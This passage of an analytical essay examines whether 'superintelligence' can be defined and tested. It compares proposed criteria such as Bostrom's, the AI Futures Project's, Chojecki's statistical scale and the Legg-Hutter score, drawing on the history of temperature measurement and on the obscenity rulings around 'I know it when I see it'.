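Agreeing on fixed points did not solve the problem of measuring temperature. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree in between. Finding out which fluid expands evenly seems to require a thermometer that is already reliable. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault asked the more modest question of which instruments agree best with others of their own kind. At high temperatures, the readings of mercury thermometers could differ by over 5°C depending on the type of glass, while air thermometers agreed to within about 0.3°C whatever the density of the air inside. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they were correct.

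Chang calls such progress "epistemic iteration". People begin with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first with the second. Rough judgements that one AI is more capable than another could serve as the first standard in developing criteria for superintelligence.

The parallel with temperature has limits. People had felt heat and cold before they built instruments to measure them, whereas nobody has met a superintelligence. Temperature also turned out to be a real quantity, but it might not have. Chemists once spoke just as confidently of phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things, and it did not exist. The history of temperature refutes the claim that a word means nothing until someone can measure what it refers to, but it doesn't prove that "superintelligence" will also turn out to refer to something real and measurable.

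The physicist Percy Bridgman faced a problem closer to that of measuring superhuman ability. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge failed, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". This doctrine, operationalism, would supply Eliot's missing premise that the word "superintelligence" has no meaning without a way to measure superintelligence. But philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard the doctrine as extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), and Bridgman later stopped presenting it as a complete theory of meaning.

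Bridgman's more modest warning, that a concept does not automatically extend beyond the range for which people defined it, still applies. A test designed for humans may reveal little about a machine that outscores all of them. He was willing to keep the old name for a new measurement if it gave the same results as the old one wherever both could be used. A proposed measure of superhuman ability could meet a similar condition by first ranking people, and AI systems below human level, in an order that existing tests support.

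### Why disputes grow as the destination nears

For decades people managed without criteria for advanced AI because no machine came close enough to need them. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares AGI with a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets, but as the trip approaches they have to settle whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and eventually which seats in which theatre. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar comparison with driving to the Bay Area. On this account, someone who has long spoken of superintelligence without defining it has done nothing wrong, though the missing definition becomes a practical problem as superintelligence gets close.

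The New York post goes further and infers from the disagreement that AGI must be close. A commenter objected that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming of Christ will look like, which hardly means that it is upon us. Another participant answered with a formula from probability theory. If *p* is the probability one gave to AGI having arrived before hearing the dispute, the probability afterwards is

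1 / (1 + *V* × (1 − *p*) / *p*)

where *V* is the probability of such a dispute if AGI has not arrived, divided by its probability if AGI has. Suppose *p* is 10%. If disputes are ten times less likely without AGI (*V* = 0.1), the probability rises to 53%. If they are almost as likely without it (*V* = 0.9), the probability rises only to 11%.

For the singularity, *V* is probably closer to 0.9. Danaylov collected more than a dozen competing definitions in 2012, when no machine was anywhere near human level. The travel comparison therefore explains well why people left the word imprecise for so long, but it is a poor way to forecast when the singularity will come.

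### The objection applies to phase two as well

The two-phase definition still includes superintelligence but moves it to phase two, which Eliot describes only as a phase "that involves super-intelligence". If nobody can specify superintelligence, and unspecified requirements are empty, then phase two is empty too. Only phase one remains, and the compromise offers nothing to the people it was meant to accommodate. A forecast of superintelligence by 2045 would then be meaningless under either definition.

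A defender of the two-phase view could reply that if phase two proves impossible to identify, people can still say when phase one arrived, whereas those who require superintelligence would have no date at all. This practical advantage comes entirely from phase one, so it supports counting human-level AI alone as the singularity, as Eliot ultimately prefers, rather than adding a second phase.

The objection also applies to phase one, because people disagree about which humans and which tasks define human level. If a term without a clear threshold were meaningless, "human-level AI" would be meaningless too. Anyone who keeps either phase has to accept that vague terms can be meaningful, so the lack of criteria does not refute those who require superintelligence.

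### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The word "heap" is vague only about how many grains are needed, and everyone agrees that adding grains brings a pile closer to being a heap. Intelligence may not have a single scale like this. Riemer and Peter write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They conclude that the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute".

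This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which they call precise and which requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence. If the comparison makes no sense, nobody can say whether AI has exceeded human intelligence, so their case against Altman would rest on self-improvement alone.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, gives a more detailed argument based on the work of the psychologist Joel Michell. Michell argued in 1997 that a quantity needs more than an order. Its amounts must also be made up of smaller amounts, as a length of two metres consists of two lengths of one metre. He accused psychologists of having begun to assign numbers to mental abilities without first checking that the abilities had this structure. An IQ score shows how far someone is from the average of a reference group, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence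 of a person who scores 70. Brock compares IQ scores with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Brock argues against people who extrapolate intelligence along a line, such as Altman, who has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But the argument is also a problem for the definition of superintelligence. On a scale that only ranks intelligence, a machine can exceed a human, but "far exceeds" has no clear meaning because the steps have no fixed size.

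There is some evidence for a common factor. In 1904, Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one type of mental test usually scored high on the other types too, a finding Brock calls the serious reply. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the errors of humans and AI systems are also correlated, provided researchers find a good measure of difficulty. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) ranked six AI systems by their suitability for 18 work activities, and the order changed very little from one activity to another. However, nearly all the activities put substantial weight on the same abilities, including language and planning, and the ranking compared AI systems with one another, whereas a human and an AI can have far less similar capability profiles.

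### A system that is ahead on every task

Those who require superintelligence do not need to win the argument about quantity. Suppose judges score three tasks from 0 to 100, and the best human at each task scores 70.

| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Writing software | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Managing a long project | 70 | 75 | 30 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **70** | **81.7** | **73.3** |
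| **Average, half the weight on the project** | **70** | **80** | **62.5** |

System A is ahead of humans whatever the weights, because its average is always between 75 and 90 and theirs is always 70. System B is ahead if the tasks count equally but behind if managing a project counts for half.

The units also matter. Suppose another judge agrees about who is better at proving theorems but thinks the gaps are small, and scores the human 70, System A 72 and System B 75. With equal weights, System B's average falls to 65, below the human's, even though the order on every task is unchanged. System A is still ahead, and showing this requires only knowing who did better on each task, not a common scale.

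D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, develop a general theory of such cases. They discuss words like "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several dimensions at once, and adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining people's preferences. Suppose that each dimension provides only an order, that gaps on different dimensions can't be compared, and that there are at least three things to rank. Then no method of combining the dimensions can meet all of these conditions:

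- It produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible set of scores.
- It ranks one thing above another if the first is ahead on every dimension.
- It compares any two things only by how those two stand on the dimensions.
- It never lets a single dimension override all the others.

Applied to intelligence, this result would give mathematical support to the claim that there is no single ladder. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that most such words are incoherent, because people use them successfully. They conclude that at least one of the theorem's assumptions must usually fail. They consider the rule about being ahead on every dimension "almost incontestable", and they think it likely that several ways of combining the dimensions are usually acceptable. A comparison is then definitely true if it holds on all of them, and indeterminate if it holds on only some. By that standard, System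 A is definitely more intelligent than the best human, but whether System B is may have no definite answer.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has challenged a slightly stronger version of the rule with an example that Hedden and Muñoz discuss. If two lives are identical except that one has more pleasure, that one might be worse because it is unbalanced. Balance may well matter to a good life, but it is much harder to see how a machine could become less intelligent overall by getting better at something.

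People can still try to choose sensible weights for systems like B. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes giving more weight to abilities that are more central to the rest of the mind, and reporting how the result changes under other weights. The best evidence of centrality would come from disabling one ability and seeing how the others change, but researchers can't ethically do this to people. So the proposal starts with correlations between human test results, which may not hold for AI.

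Good's definition describes something like System A, because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in "all the intellectual activities". The definition doesn't require a ladder of intelligence. Humans and machines are very different, but we can still compare what they do, just as we can say that a crane lifts more than any weightlifter even though it has no muscles. The word "far" doesn't require a general unit of intelligence either, because people can measure the machine's lead on each task in terms that suit it. For example, a machine that does in an hour what takes the best expert a year is far ahead at that task.

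Avoiding weights requires a very strict definition, under which a machine that surpassed everyone at everything except telling jokes would not qualify. The more common definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, would count that machine as superintelligent, but someone would then have to decide which failures are minor, which again means choosing weights. The AI of late 2026 has a profile like System B's. It proves famous theorems but fails at the routine work of a small research organisation, so whether it is more intelligent than people depends on which tasks one thinks matter most.

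## What criteria for superintelligence have been proposed?

Eliot's premise that nobody can specify superintelligence was already doubtful when he wrote it. By 2020, there were Good's 1965 definition, a 2007 mathematical measure of intelligence and a widely quoted 2014 definition. Researchers have since published several more, some of them quantitative. Nearly all of them require a machine to be at least as good as human experts, but they differ on which experts, on what share of tasks and how far ahead the machine must be.

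### Expert level in every field

Thompson gives the most lenient definition in *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, where AGI performs like an average human and superintelligence only has to match, not surpass, an expert "in practically any field". Mollick's standard for AGI is similar to Thompson's for superintelligence, so the same machine could count as AGI by Mollick's definition and as superintelligence by Thompson's.

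Thompson lists 50 signs of superintelligence and marks each as achieved, partially achieved or not achieved. Anyone can apply such a list if its items are clear. Goldfeder and colleagues object to every checklist of fixed skills and would instead measure how fast a system adapts, but that measure still needs a threshold. For example, if a machine that learns accountancy in a day counts as superintelligent, someone has to decide whether one that takes a month does too.

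Other authors would classify Thompson's machine differently. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, but their own definition requires more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as a separate milestone, reached before superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets an even higher threshold for superintelligence, beyond what large groups of top experts could do together, and calls a broadly expert-level system "expert-competitive".

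### Ahead or far ahead

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a superintelligence to surpass people in virtually all domains but does not specify by how much. An AI slightly better than people at nearly everything would qualify, whereas Eliot assigned this intermediate case to neither side. The paper adds that a superintelligence can "potentially set its own goals", which concerns independence more than ability. This criterion is hard to apply because "potentially" could mean that the machine must be able to set goals or only that it might.

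In the best-known definition, from the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom "tentatively" applied the word to any mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The longer quotation in *AI as IA* (2025) shows that Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build such a mind and whether it would be conscious. That makes the definition easier to apply, since judges would only have to look at what the system can do.

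Bostrom also wrote of "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and are useless outside it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, prefers to call these "savants", which include both pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold. Sotos illustrates the difference with an imaginary superintelligence that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains and a savant that beats them in only two. If 17 of 20 counts as "virtually all", the phrase means 85%. Other authors use 95%, which would allow only one failure in 20.

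Judges could apply Bostrom's definition to extreme cases. The AI of late 2026 clearly fails it, since it falls short of human employees at much routine work. A machine that made a century of progress in every science within a week, and was as far ahead in everything else, would clearly pass. The definition is harder to apply between these cases because it doesn't specify how much "greatly" is, which domains are "of interest" or which humans to compare the machine with.

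### Better than every individual

The top level of the scale by Morris and colleagues is "Superhuman". According to a summary by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a system at this level outperforms 100% of skilled humans. Judges could compare the system with the best person at each task wherever people already compete or take the same tests. The comparison would be harder for work such as running a ministry, where no two people face the same situation.

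This level requires no minimum lead over the best human. In the example with three tasks, where the best human scored 70 on each, a machine scoring 71 on every task would qualify, and so would one scoring 100. Under Bostrom's definition, only the machine scoring 100 might qualify. The best human scores can also rise as people improve, so a machine with a small lead could stop qualifying without getting any worse.

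Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, shows what can happen when a definition allows no exceptions. Ismail's superhuman AI has to meet three conditions:

- It outperforms a representative human in at least one game.
- That human doesn't outperform it in any game.
- Experts do not judge its play to be below average in any game.

"Game" has a broad meaning here and includes situations where both players can gain. The players swap roles and repeat the game to make the contest fair. One player outperforms the other only if its expected payoff is higher no matter how many times they repeat the contest.

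Ismail then proves that no machine can meet the definition if its human opponent can read its code, always chooses the best reply and cannot be predicted by the machine. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the total prize grows each time someone continues. The standard solution in game theory is to stop at once, but in experiments people usually continue for a while and earn more. A machine that nearly always stops at once therefore plays below average. If it often continues, an opponent who has read its code can stop at the most profitable moment and outperform it.

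The result depends on giving the human an unusual advantage, and one lost game is weak evidence about a machine that is ahead at everything else. Still, the result shows why most authors write "virtually all" and accept the vagueness. Ismail concedes that judging what counts as superhuman is always partly subjective, since in many games it is unclear what average play would be.

### A lead measured against the human range

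The AI Futures Project puts a number on "far". Its definition reads: "The gap between an ASI and the best humans is 2x greater" than those humans' own lead over the median professional, and this must hold for nearly every cognitive task. A footnote to a related milestone, for AI that does AI research, makes clear that this means twice as large:

(AI − best human) = 2 × (best human − median human)

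The forecasters measure both gaps in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people's abilities vary. They imagine drawing unlimited people from the same population, "from parallel Earths", and finding the percentile at which a person would match the AI. They then use the normal curve to convert that percentile into standard deviations.

For example, suppose the best person at a task is one in a million among those trained for it. On the normal curve, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligence would have to be another 9.5 standard deviations above the best person, or about 14.3 above the median. Fewer than one person in 10<sup>45</sup> would be that good, and only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived.

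So nobody could apply the formula by looking up how well such a person performs. Judges would have to extrapolate from people who exist, and the answer would depend on the curve they chose. The definition does offer a reply to the objection that "far exceeds" means nothing on a scale that only ranks, because the spread of human ability provides a unit for each task, even if intelligence in general has none. But that unit becomes less reliable further beyond the human range, where a definition of superintelligence has to apply.

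For the comparison group, the forecasters imagine that everyone who took the SAT, an American university admission test, had trained for the job. The actual median professional would be an uneven standard because professions differ in size and in how carefully they select people. The forecasters ask whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required level, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

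A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that a definition containing "virtually all" is useless unless it specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared such a definition to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, where reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%. The 95% figure resolves this ambiguity for remote jobs, but it leaves out manual work. It also counts jobs instead of tasks, and an AI could automate most of the tasks in every job without completely automating any job.

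### A lead that passes a statistical test

The scale in Przemyslaw Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) comes closest to a test that somebody could run now. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use. It begins with simple scripted automation, reaches "full AGI" at level 4 and ends with superintelligence at level 5.

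Evaluators sort tasks into families of similar ones and give an AI and a team of human experts the same tasks under the same conditions. Each result gets a quality score between 0 and 1. For each family, the margin is

*m* = (*q*<sub>AI</sub> − *q*<sub>human</sub>) / (*s* / √*n*)

where the two *q*s are the average scores, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences from task to task, and *n* is the number of tasks. The AI counts as superhuman in a family if *m* reaches a threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families in which it does so:

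Γ = (families with *m* ≥ 2) / (all families)

Chojecki's rule for superintelligence requires a coverage of at least 0.95, but it also requires the AI to reach the threshold in every family, which would make coverage 1. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the lower figure "as a reminder", so evaluators would first have to decide whether a single failure is allowed.

A more serious weakness of the margin is that it rises with the number of tasks, even if the AI's average lead stays the same. If the AI leads by an average of 0.04 across a family of 25 tasks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the margin is 0.04 / (0.10 / √25) = 2. With 100 tasks and the same standard deviation, an average lead of 0.02 gives the same margin, since 0.02 / (0.10 / √100) = 2.

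| Tasks in the family | Average lead needed for a margin of 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.089 |
| 25 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |

An AI that is barely better than the experts becomes "superhuman" if there are enough tasks, while one with a much larger lead can fall short of the label if there are only five, the fewest the scale allows. The formula measures how confident evaluators can be that the AI is ahead, whereas Good and Bostrom wanted to know whether it is far ahead. Leaving out the √*n* would fix this. A lead of 0.04 would then be 0.4 standard deviations regardless of the number of tasks, and someone could decide how many count as far ahead.

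Chojecki sets five further conditions. The AI must score at least 0.9 for coordination, for the accuracy of its predictions, for output per dollar and, if it is a robot, for physical work. It must keep finding new tools and improving itself, and the returns on its self-improvement must not fall in most families. These last two conditions would exclude a machine that surpassed everyone at everything and then stopped improving. They describe something like an intelligence explosion, whereas most authors define superintelligence as a level of ability.

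The remaining condition looks more like a requirement that superintelligence be well above AGI. An index that combines ten abilities must rise two "steps" above its value at full AGI. In one version, each step divides the shortfall from a perfect score by a fixed factor. If the factor is about 2.7 and an AGI scores 0.90, two steps cut the shortfall from 0.10 to about 0.014, so a superintelligence needs roughly 0.986. But evaluators may set a perfect score on each ability at the performance of an expert team, and performance above that level doesn't raise the score. An index built this way could not distinguish a machine that equals expert teams from one that is a thousand times better.

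Chojecki wants evaluators to publish the size of the steps and the other thresholds in advance. This would stop anyone from changing them after seeing the results, but whoever runs the evaluation would still set them.

### Outperforming a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts, not just individuals, in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They use "AGI" for roughly the level of the median human and want superintelligence to be a clear step above it. The system has to beat the best that people could achieve, so if one person would do better at a task than a group, it has to beat that person. A single superintelligence may itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Because the standard is so high, the report doesn't have to define the boundary between an individual and a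 collective.

Comparing machines with people is also difficult because people become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could, in principle, always match a superintelligence by first building one of their own and asking it to do the task. They therefore limit the people to the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work under that limit for ten years on a single problem. It should also take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

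Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have to do better in about a year. The report compares groups of this size to entire specialised research fields or large corporations.

Nobody can run this test as written, because it would mean keeping thousands of experts away from modern technology for a decade. A rough substitute is to look at problems that a field has tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades when an OpenAI system produced a solution in 2026, so AI arguably met the bar on that task. But those mathematicians were not a coordinated group of tens of thousands, so the imaginary team might have done better than the real field. The definition also requires reliable success in virtually all domains, so a single proof in mathematics would not satisfy it.

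For most other work there is no such record. Nobody knows how good a legal brief or a city's transport plan would be if 20,000 experts spent ten years on it. Some tasks also have a ceiling. One competent accountant can add up a column of figures correctly, so the experts could not produce a better answer, and a machine could only improve on the accountant by being faster.

The report considers and rejects another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Genewein and colleagues think this bar is higher than their own, perhaps much higher if people who use AI can keep contributing long after machines have passed them. In chess, for example, people were not yet obsolete when programs could already beat every human player. Ihor Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity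 Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* cites evidence from 2018 that people working with chess programs could outperform both people alone and programs alone.

Genewein and colleagues reject the definition because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking to a superintelligence's work, they would still be needed to direct that work towards something they find useful. This is a good objection to the name but a weaker one to the test, which is easier to run than the one they prefer. Evaluators could give the same tasks to an AI alone and to an AI with a team of experts, then compare the results. They would still have to choose the tasks and decide how small a difference counts as "virtually identical".

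### The Legg-Hutter score

Genewein and colleagues picture intelligence as a continuous scale on which superintelligence lies well above AGI, so they do not think they need an exact threshold. They take the scale from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition doesn't mention people, so a score based on it, unlike a percentile, can go higher than the best human's.

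An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed each round and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

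When rewards are added up, which of two agents scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a time limit, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own built-in balance between early and late rewards.

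The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more.

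With just two environments, of 3 and 5 bits, the weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one would score 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.10625. An agent that earns 0.6 and 1.0 would get the same score, because its 0.8 advantage in the complex environment only makes up for its 0.2 disadvantage in the simple one. The formula therefore weights the parts of an uneven capability profile by the simplicity of the environments, regardless of what people find important.

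No one can calculate the score exactly, because *K* is incomputable, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. To find the shortest program that produces an environment, one could try every program, starting with the shortest. Some would keep running, and there is no general way to determine whether a running program will ever finish (the halting problem). One of the unfinished programs might still produce the environment, so one could never be sure of having found the shortest.

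The result also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, and no language is the natural choice. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that environments based on lists have short programs in a language designed for handling lists, so they get more weight.

Legg and Veness nevertheless built a version that runs on an ordinary computer. They use random programs in a tiny language as environments. Shorter programs come up more often, so the sampling itself gives them more weight. They discard any program that computes for more than 1,000 steps in a round, so they don't have to know whether it would ever finish. They run each program twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

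They used this test to compare several simple learning programs, and it could in principle rank more powerful ones. But they note that a simple language favours small abstract and logical problems, like those in some IQ tests. A language that made realistic environments more likely would give a more informative test, but it would be far harder to develop. The existing test doesn't use such a language, so a machine with a record score might still be unable to manage a hospital.

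Even an exact score would not show where superintelligence begins, because the scale is continuous, has no thresholds, and nobody can work out where people would fall on it. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score by definition and that no computer can run. Genewein and colleagues use the score as a reason to think that "far more intelligent than a human" has a meaning, rather than as a literal measurement. This helps answer the claim that intelligence is not a quantity, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

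### Growth without limit

The strong singularity, in which a measure of machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time, was Kendiukhov's way of avoiding the choice of a threshold. In the model, *A* stands for machine intelligence and *I* for human intelligence, which stays constant. While people design the machines, progress depends on human intelligence, and *A* grows exponentially:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *I* × *A*

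Once *A* reaches *I*, the weak singularity is at hand and machines take over the design work. The growth rate then depends on their own intelligence, which keeps rising:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*<sup>2</sup>

The solution is *A* = 1 / (1/*I* − *kt*), with *t* counted from the takeover. It becomes infinite when *kt* equals 1/*I*. For illustration, Kendiukhov measures machine intelligence by processor speed, assumes that it doubles every 18 months, and has people start 100 times ahead. Machines then catch up after about ten years. They reach 1.9 times the human level one year after catching up, 13 times after two years, and infinity about two months later.

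Kendiukhov acknowledges that no real system could meet this criterion, because physical limits would stop the growth first. Observers could at most see that progress was following such a curve. They would also need a measure of intelligence to plot, and processor speed is a poor one.

The criterion can also produce strange results. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the machine's intelligence, intelligence still grows faster and faster and passes every finite level, but it never becomes infinite at any particular date. The machines would eventually be a billion times more capable than people by this measure without there being a strong singularity. Kendiukhov argues that the strong definition prevents people from mistaking something else for the singularity, but it would also miss a case like this one.

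### Which complaint survives

The proposals below are ordered roughly from most lenient to strictest. The Legg-Hutter score has no natural place in this order because it is a scale with no threshold.

| Proposal | What it requires | Could judges apply it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Expert level in practically any field | Yes, with a checklist | Which fields and indicators count |
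| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Surpassing people in virtually all domains | Roughly | Which people; what setting its own goals involves |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Outperforming every skilled human | Yes, where people take the same tests | How large the lead must be |
| Chojecki | A statistically significant lead over expert teams, plus five other conditions | Yes, once someone sets the thresholds | Whether the lead is large |
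| Bostrom | Greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains | Only in clear cases | What "greatly" means |
| AI Futures Project | A lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional | Only by extrapolation | How to measure ability beyond the human range |
| Genewein and colleagues | Outperforming tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and 2010 technology | Only by rough historical comparison | What such a group would achieve |
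| Human obsolescence | People add nothing to the system's performance | Yes, in principle | Which tasks; how small a contribution is nothing |
| Strong singularity | Infinite intelligence in finite time | No | How to measure intelligence |
| Legg-Hutter score | Nothing; it ranks agents by average reward over all computable environments | Only through approximations | Where superintelligence begins |

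Superintelligence already had definitions in 2020, when Eliot complained that it had none. He had a better case if he meant numerical criteria, since the proposals by Chojecki, the AI Futures Project, and Genewein and colleagues all appeared later.

The complaint that there is no test for superintelligence is partly right. Judges could establish that a machine outperforms every human expert on a large set of tasks, and they could check whether people still improve its work. But they cannot directly measure how far ahead it is once it has passed the human range. This would matter mainly for a machine with a modest lead, because one with an enormous lead would pass any test people can run.

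The complaint that nobody agrees on a threshold still holds. A machine that matched the best specialist in every field would meet Thompson's standard for superintelligence but not the AI Futures Project's, and more test results would not change that. Phase two, like phase one, has several competing standards and no agreed way to choose between them. But anyone who forecasts superintelligence by 2045 can now say which of these standards they mean, which Eliot thought they could not do.

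## Is "I'll know it when I see it" a usable test?

Superintelligence has several definitions and no agreed threshold, so people may fall back on "I'll know it when I see it," an answer that Eliot dismissed in a single sentence. Such judgement works well for many things that nobody can define, but when three leaders of AI companies relied on it in 2026 to decide whether the singularity had begun, they reached conflicting conclusions. One of them also contradicted what he had said less than five months earlier.

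### A film in Ohio

The phrase comes from a court case about a French film. Nico Jacobellis, who managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, showed *The Lovers*, and the state objected almost entirely to one love scene near the end. An Ohio court convicted him of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film and fined him $2,500. The US Supreme Court had held in 1957 that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect obscenity, so his appeal depended largely on whether the film was obscene.

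The Court overturned the conviction in 1964, but the six justices in the majority could not agree on a reason. They wrote four opinions, none supported by more than two justices, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. In his one-paragraph opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that states could punish only "hard-core pornography", which he would not try to define further. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and "the motion picture involved in this case is not that."

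People who borrow the phrase usually drop its ending, in which Stewart said that the film did not belong to the category. To decide that, he only had to see that it was nothing like the clear examples. He was also writing about a kind of material that already existed, whereas Eliot's opponents say "I'll know it", in the future tense, about something nobody has ever seen.

Other U.S. Supreme Court justices watched the same film and reacted differently, and Stewart's confidence gave them no reason to change their minds. Justice Arthur Goldberg found the love scene so "fragmentary and fleeting" that only a censor's warning would make an audience notice anything questionable. Justice John Marshall Harlan would have upheld the conviction, but he admitted that the result ultimately depended on how the material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges". Chief Justice Earl Warren, who also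 dissented, asked who could define hard-core pornography any more clearly than obscenity.

### From case-by-case judgement to a three-part test

No majority adopted Stewart's phrase as a rule, but the Court soon decided cases in much the same way. From 1967 it overturned convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate test, found the material not obscene. It disposed of 31 cases this way. In *Miller v. California* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that the practice had turned the Court into an "unreviewable board of censorship".

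The defendant in that case had advertised sex books by post, and a restaurant manager and his mother had opened one of the envelopes. Five of the nine justices agreed on a new test. A state may treat a work as obscene only if all of these conditions hold:

- The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
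- The work depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The new test still left much to judgement, because someone has to decide what is patently offensive or seriously artistic. Justice William Brennan made this objection the same day in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, in a dissent that Stewart joined. He thought the meaning of such terms varies with the "experience, outlook, and even idiosyncrasies" of whoever defines them. He quoted Stewart's phrase and concluded that the justices were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance". In 1957 the Court had conceded that some cases might be marginal, but Brennan now found that nearly every case was.

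The three-part test broke one large judgement into smaller ones. Two people who disagree about a book can now tell whether they disagree about its offensiveness or its literary value. The test also specifies whose reaction counts and requires states to define the forbidden conduct in advance. A criterion for superintelligence could help in the same way, even if it left some questions to human judges.

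### Cowen's verdict on o3

The economist Tyler Cowen applied Stewart's phrase to AI in April 2025, when OpenAI released its model o3. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* He dismissed benchmarks and suggested, "Maybe AGI is like porn — I know it when I see it," adding that he had now seen it.

Cowen proposed asking o3 lots of questions and then asking yourself how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. This compares the model with the user's expectations. After the same conversation, someone who expected AGI to be a brilliant conversation partner might conclude that o3 is AGI, while someone who expected it to hold down a job might not.

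The next day, in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus complained that Cowen ignored the existing definitions of AGI and never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. The second complaint is more damaging because, without an explanation, nobody else can apply Cowen's standard to the next model or check that he applies it consistently.

Marcus also reported that one critic, Colin Fraser, found o3 about 87% accurate at adding large whole numbers. That is terrible for a calculator but weak evidence against human-level ability, since many people would do worse in their heads. Ethan Mollick, who is usually optimistic about AI, thought o3 was at best a "jagged" AGI.

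In the same post, Cowen wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. If Cowen was right on both points, phase one began in April 2025 without the upheaval that was Eliot's reason for counting human-level AI as a singularity.

### The declarations of 2026

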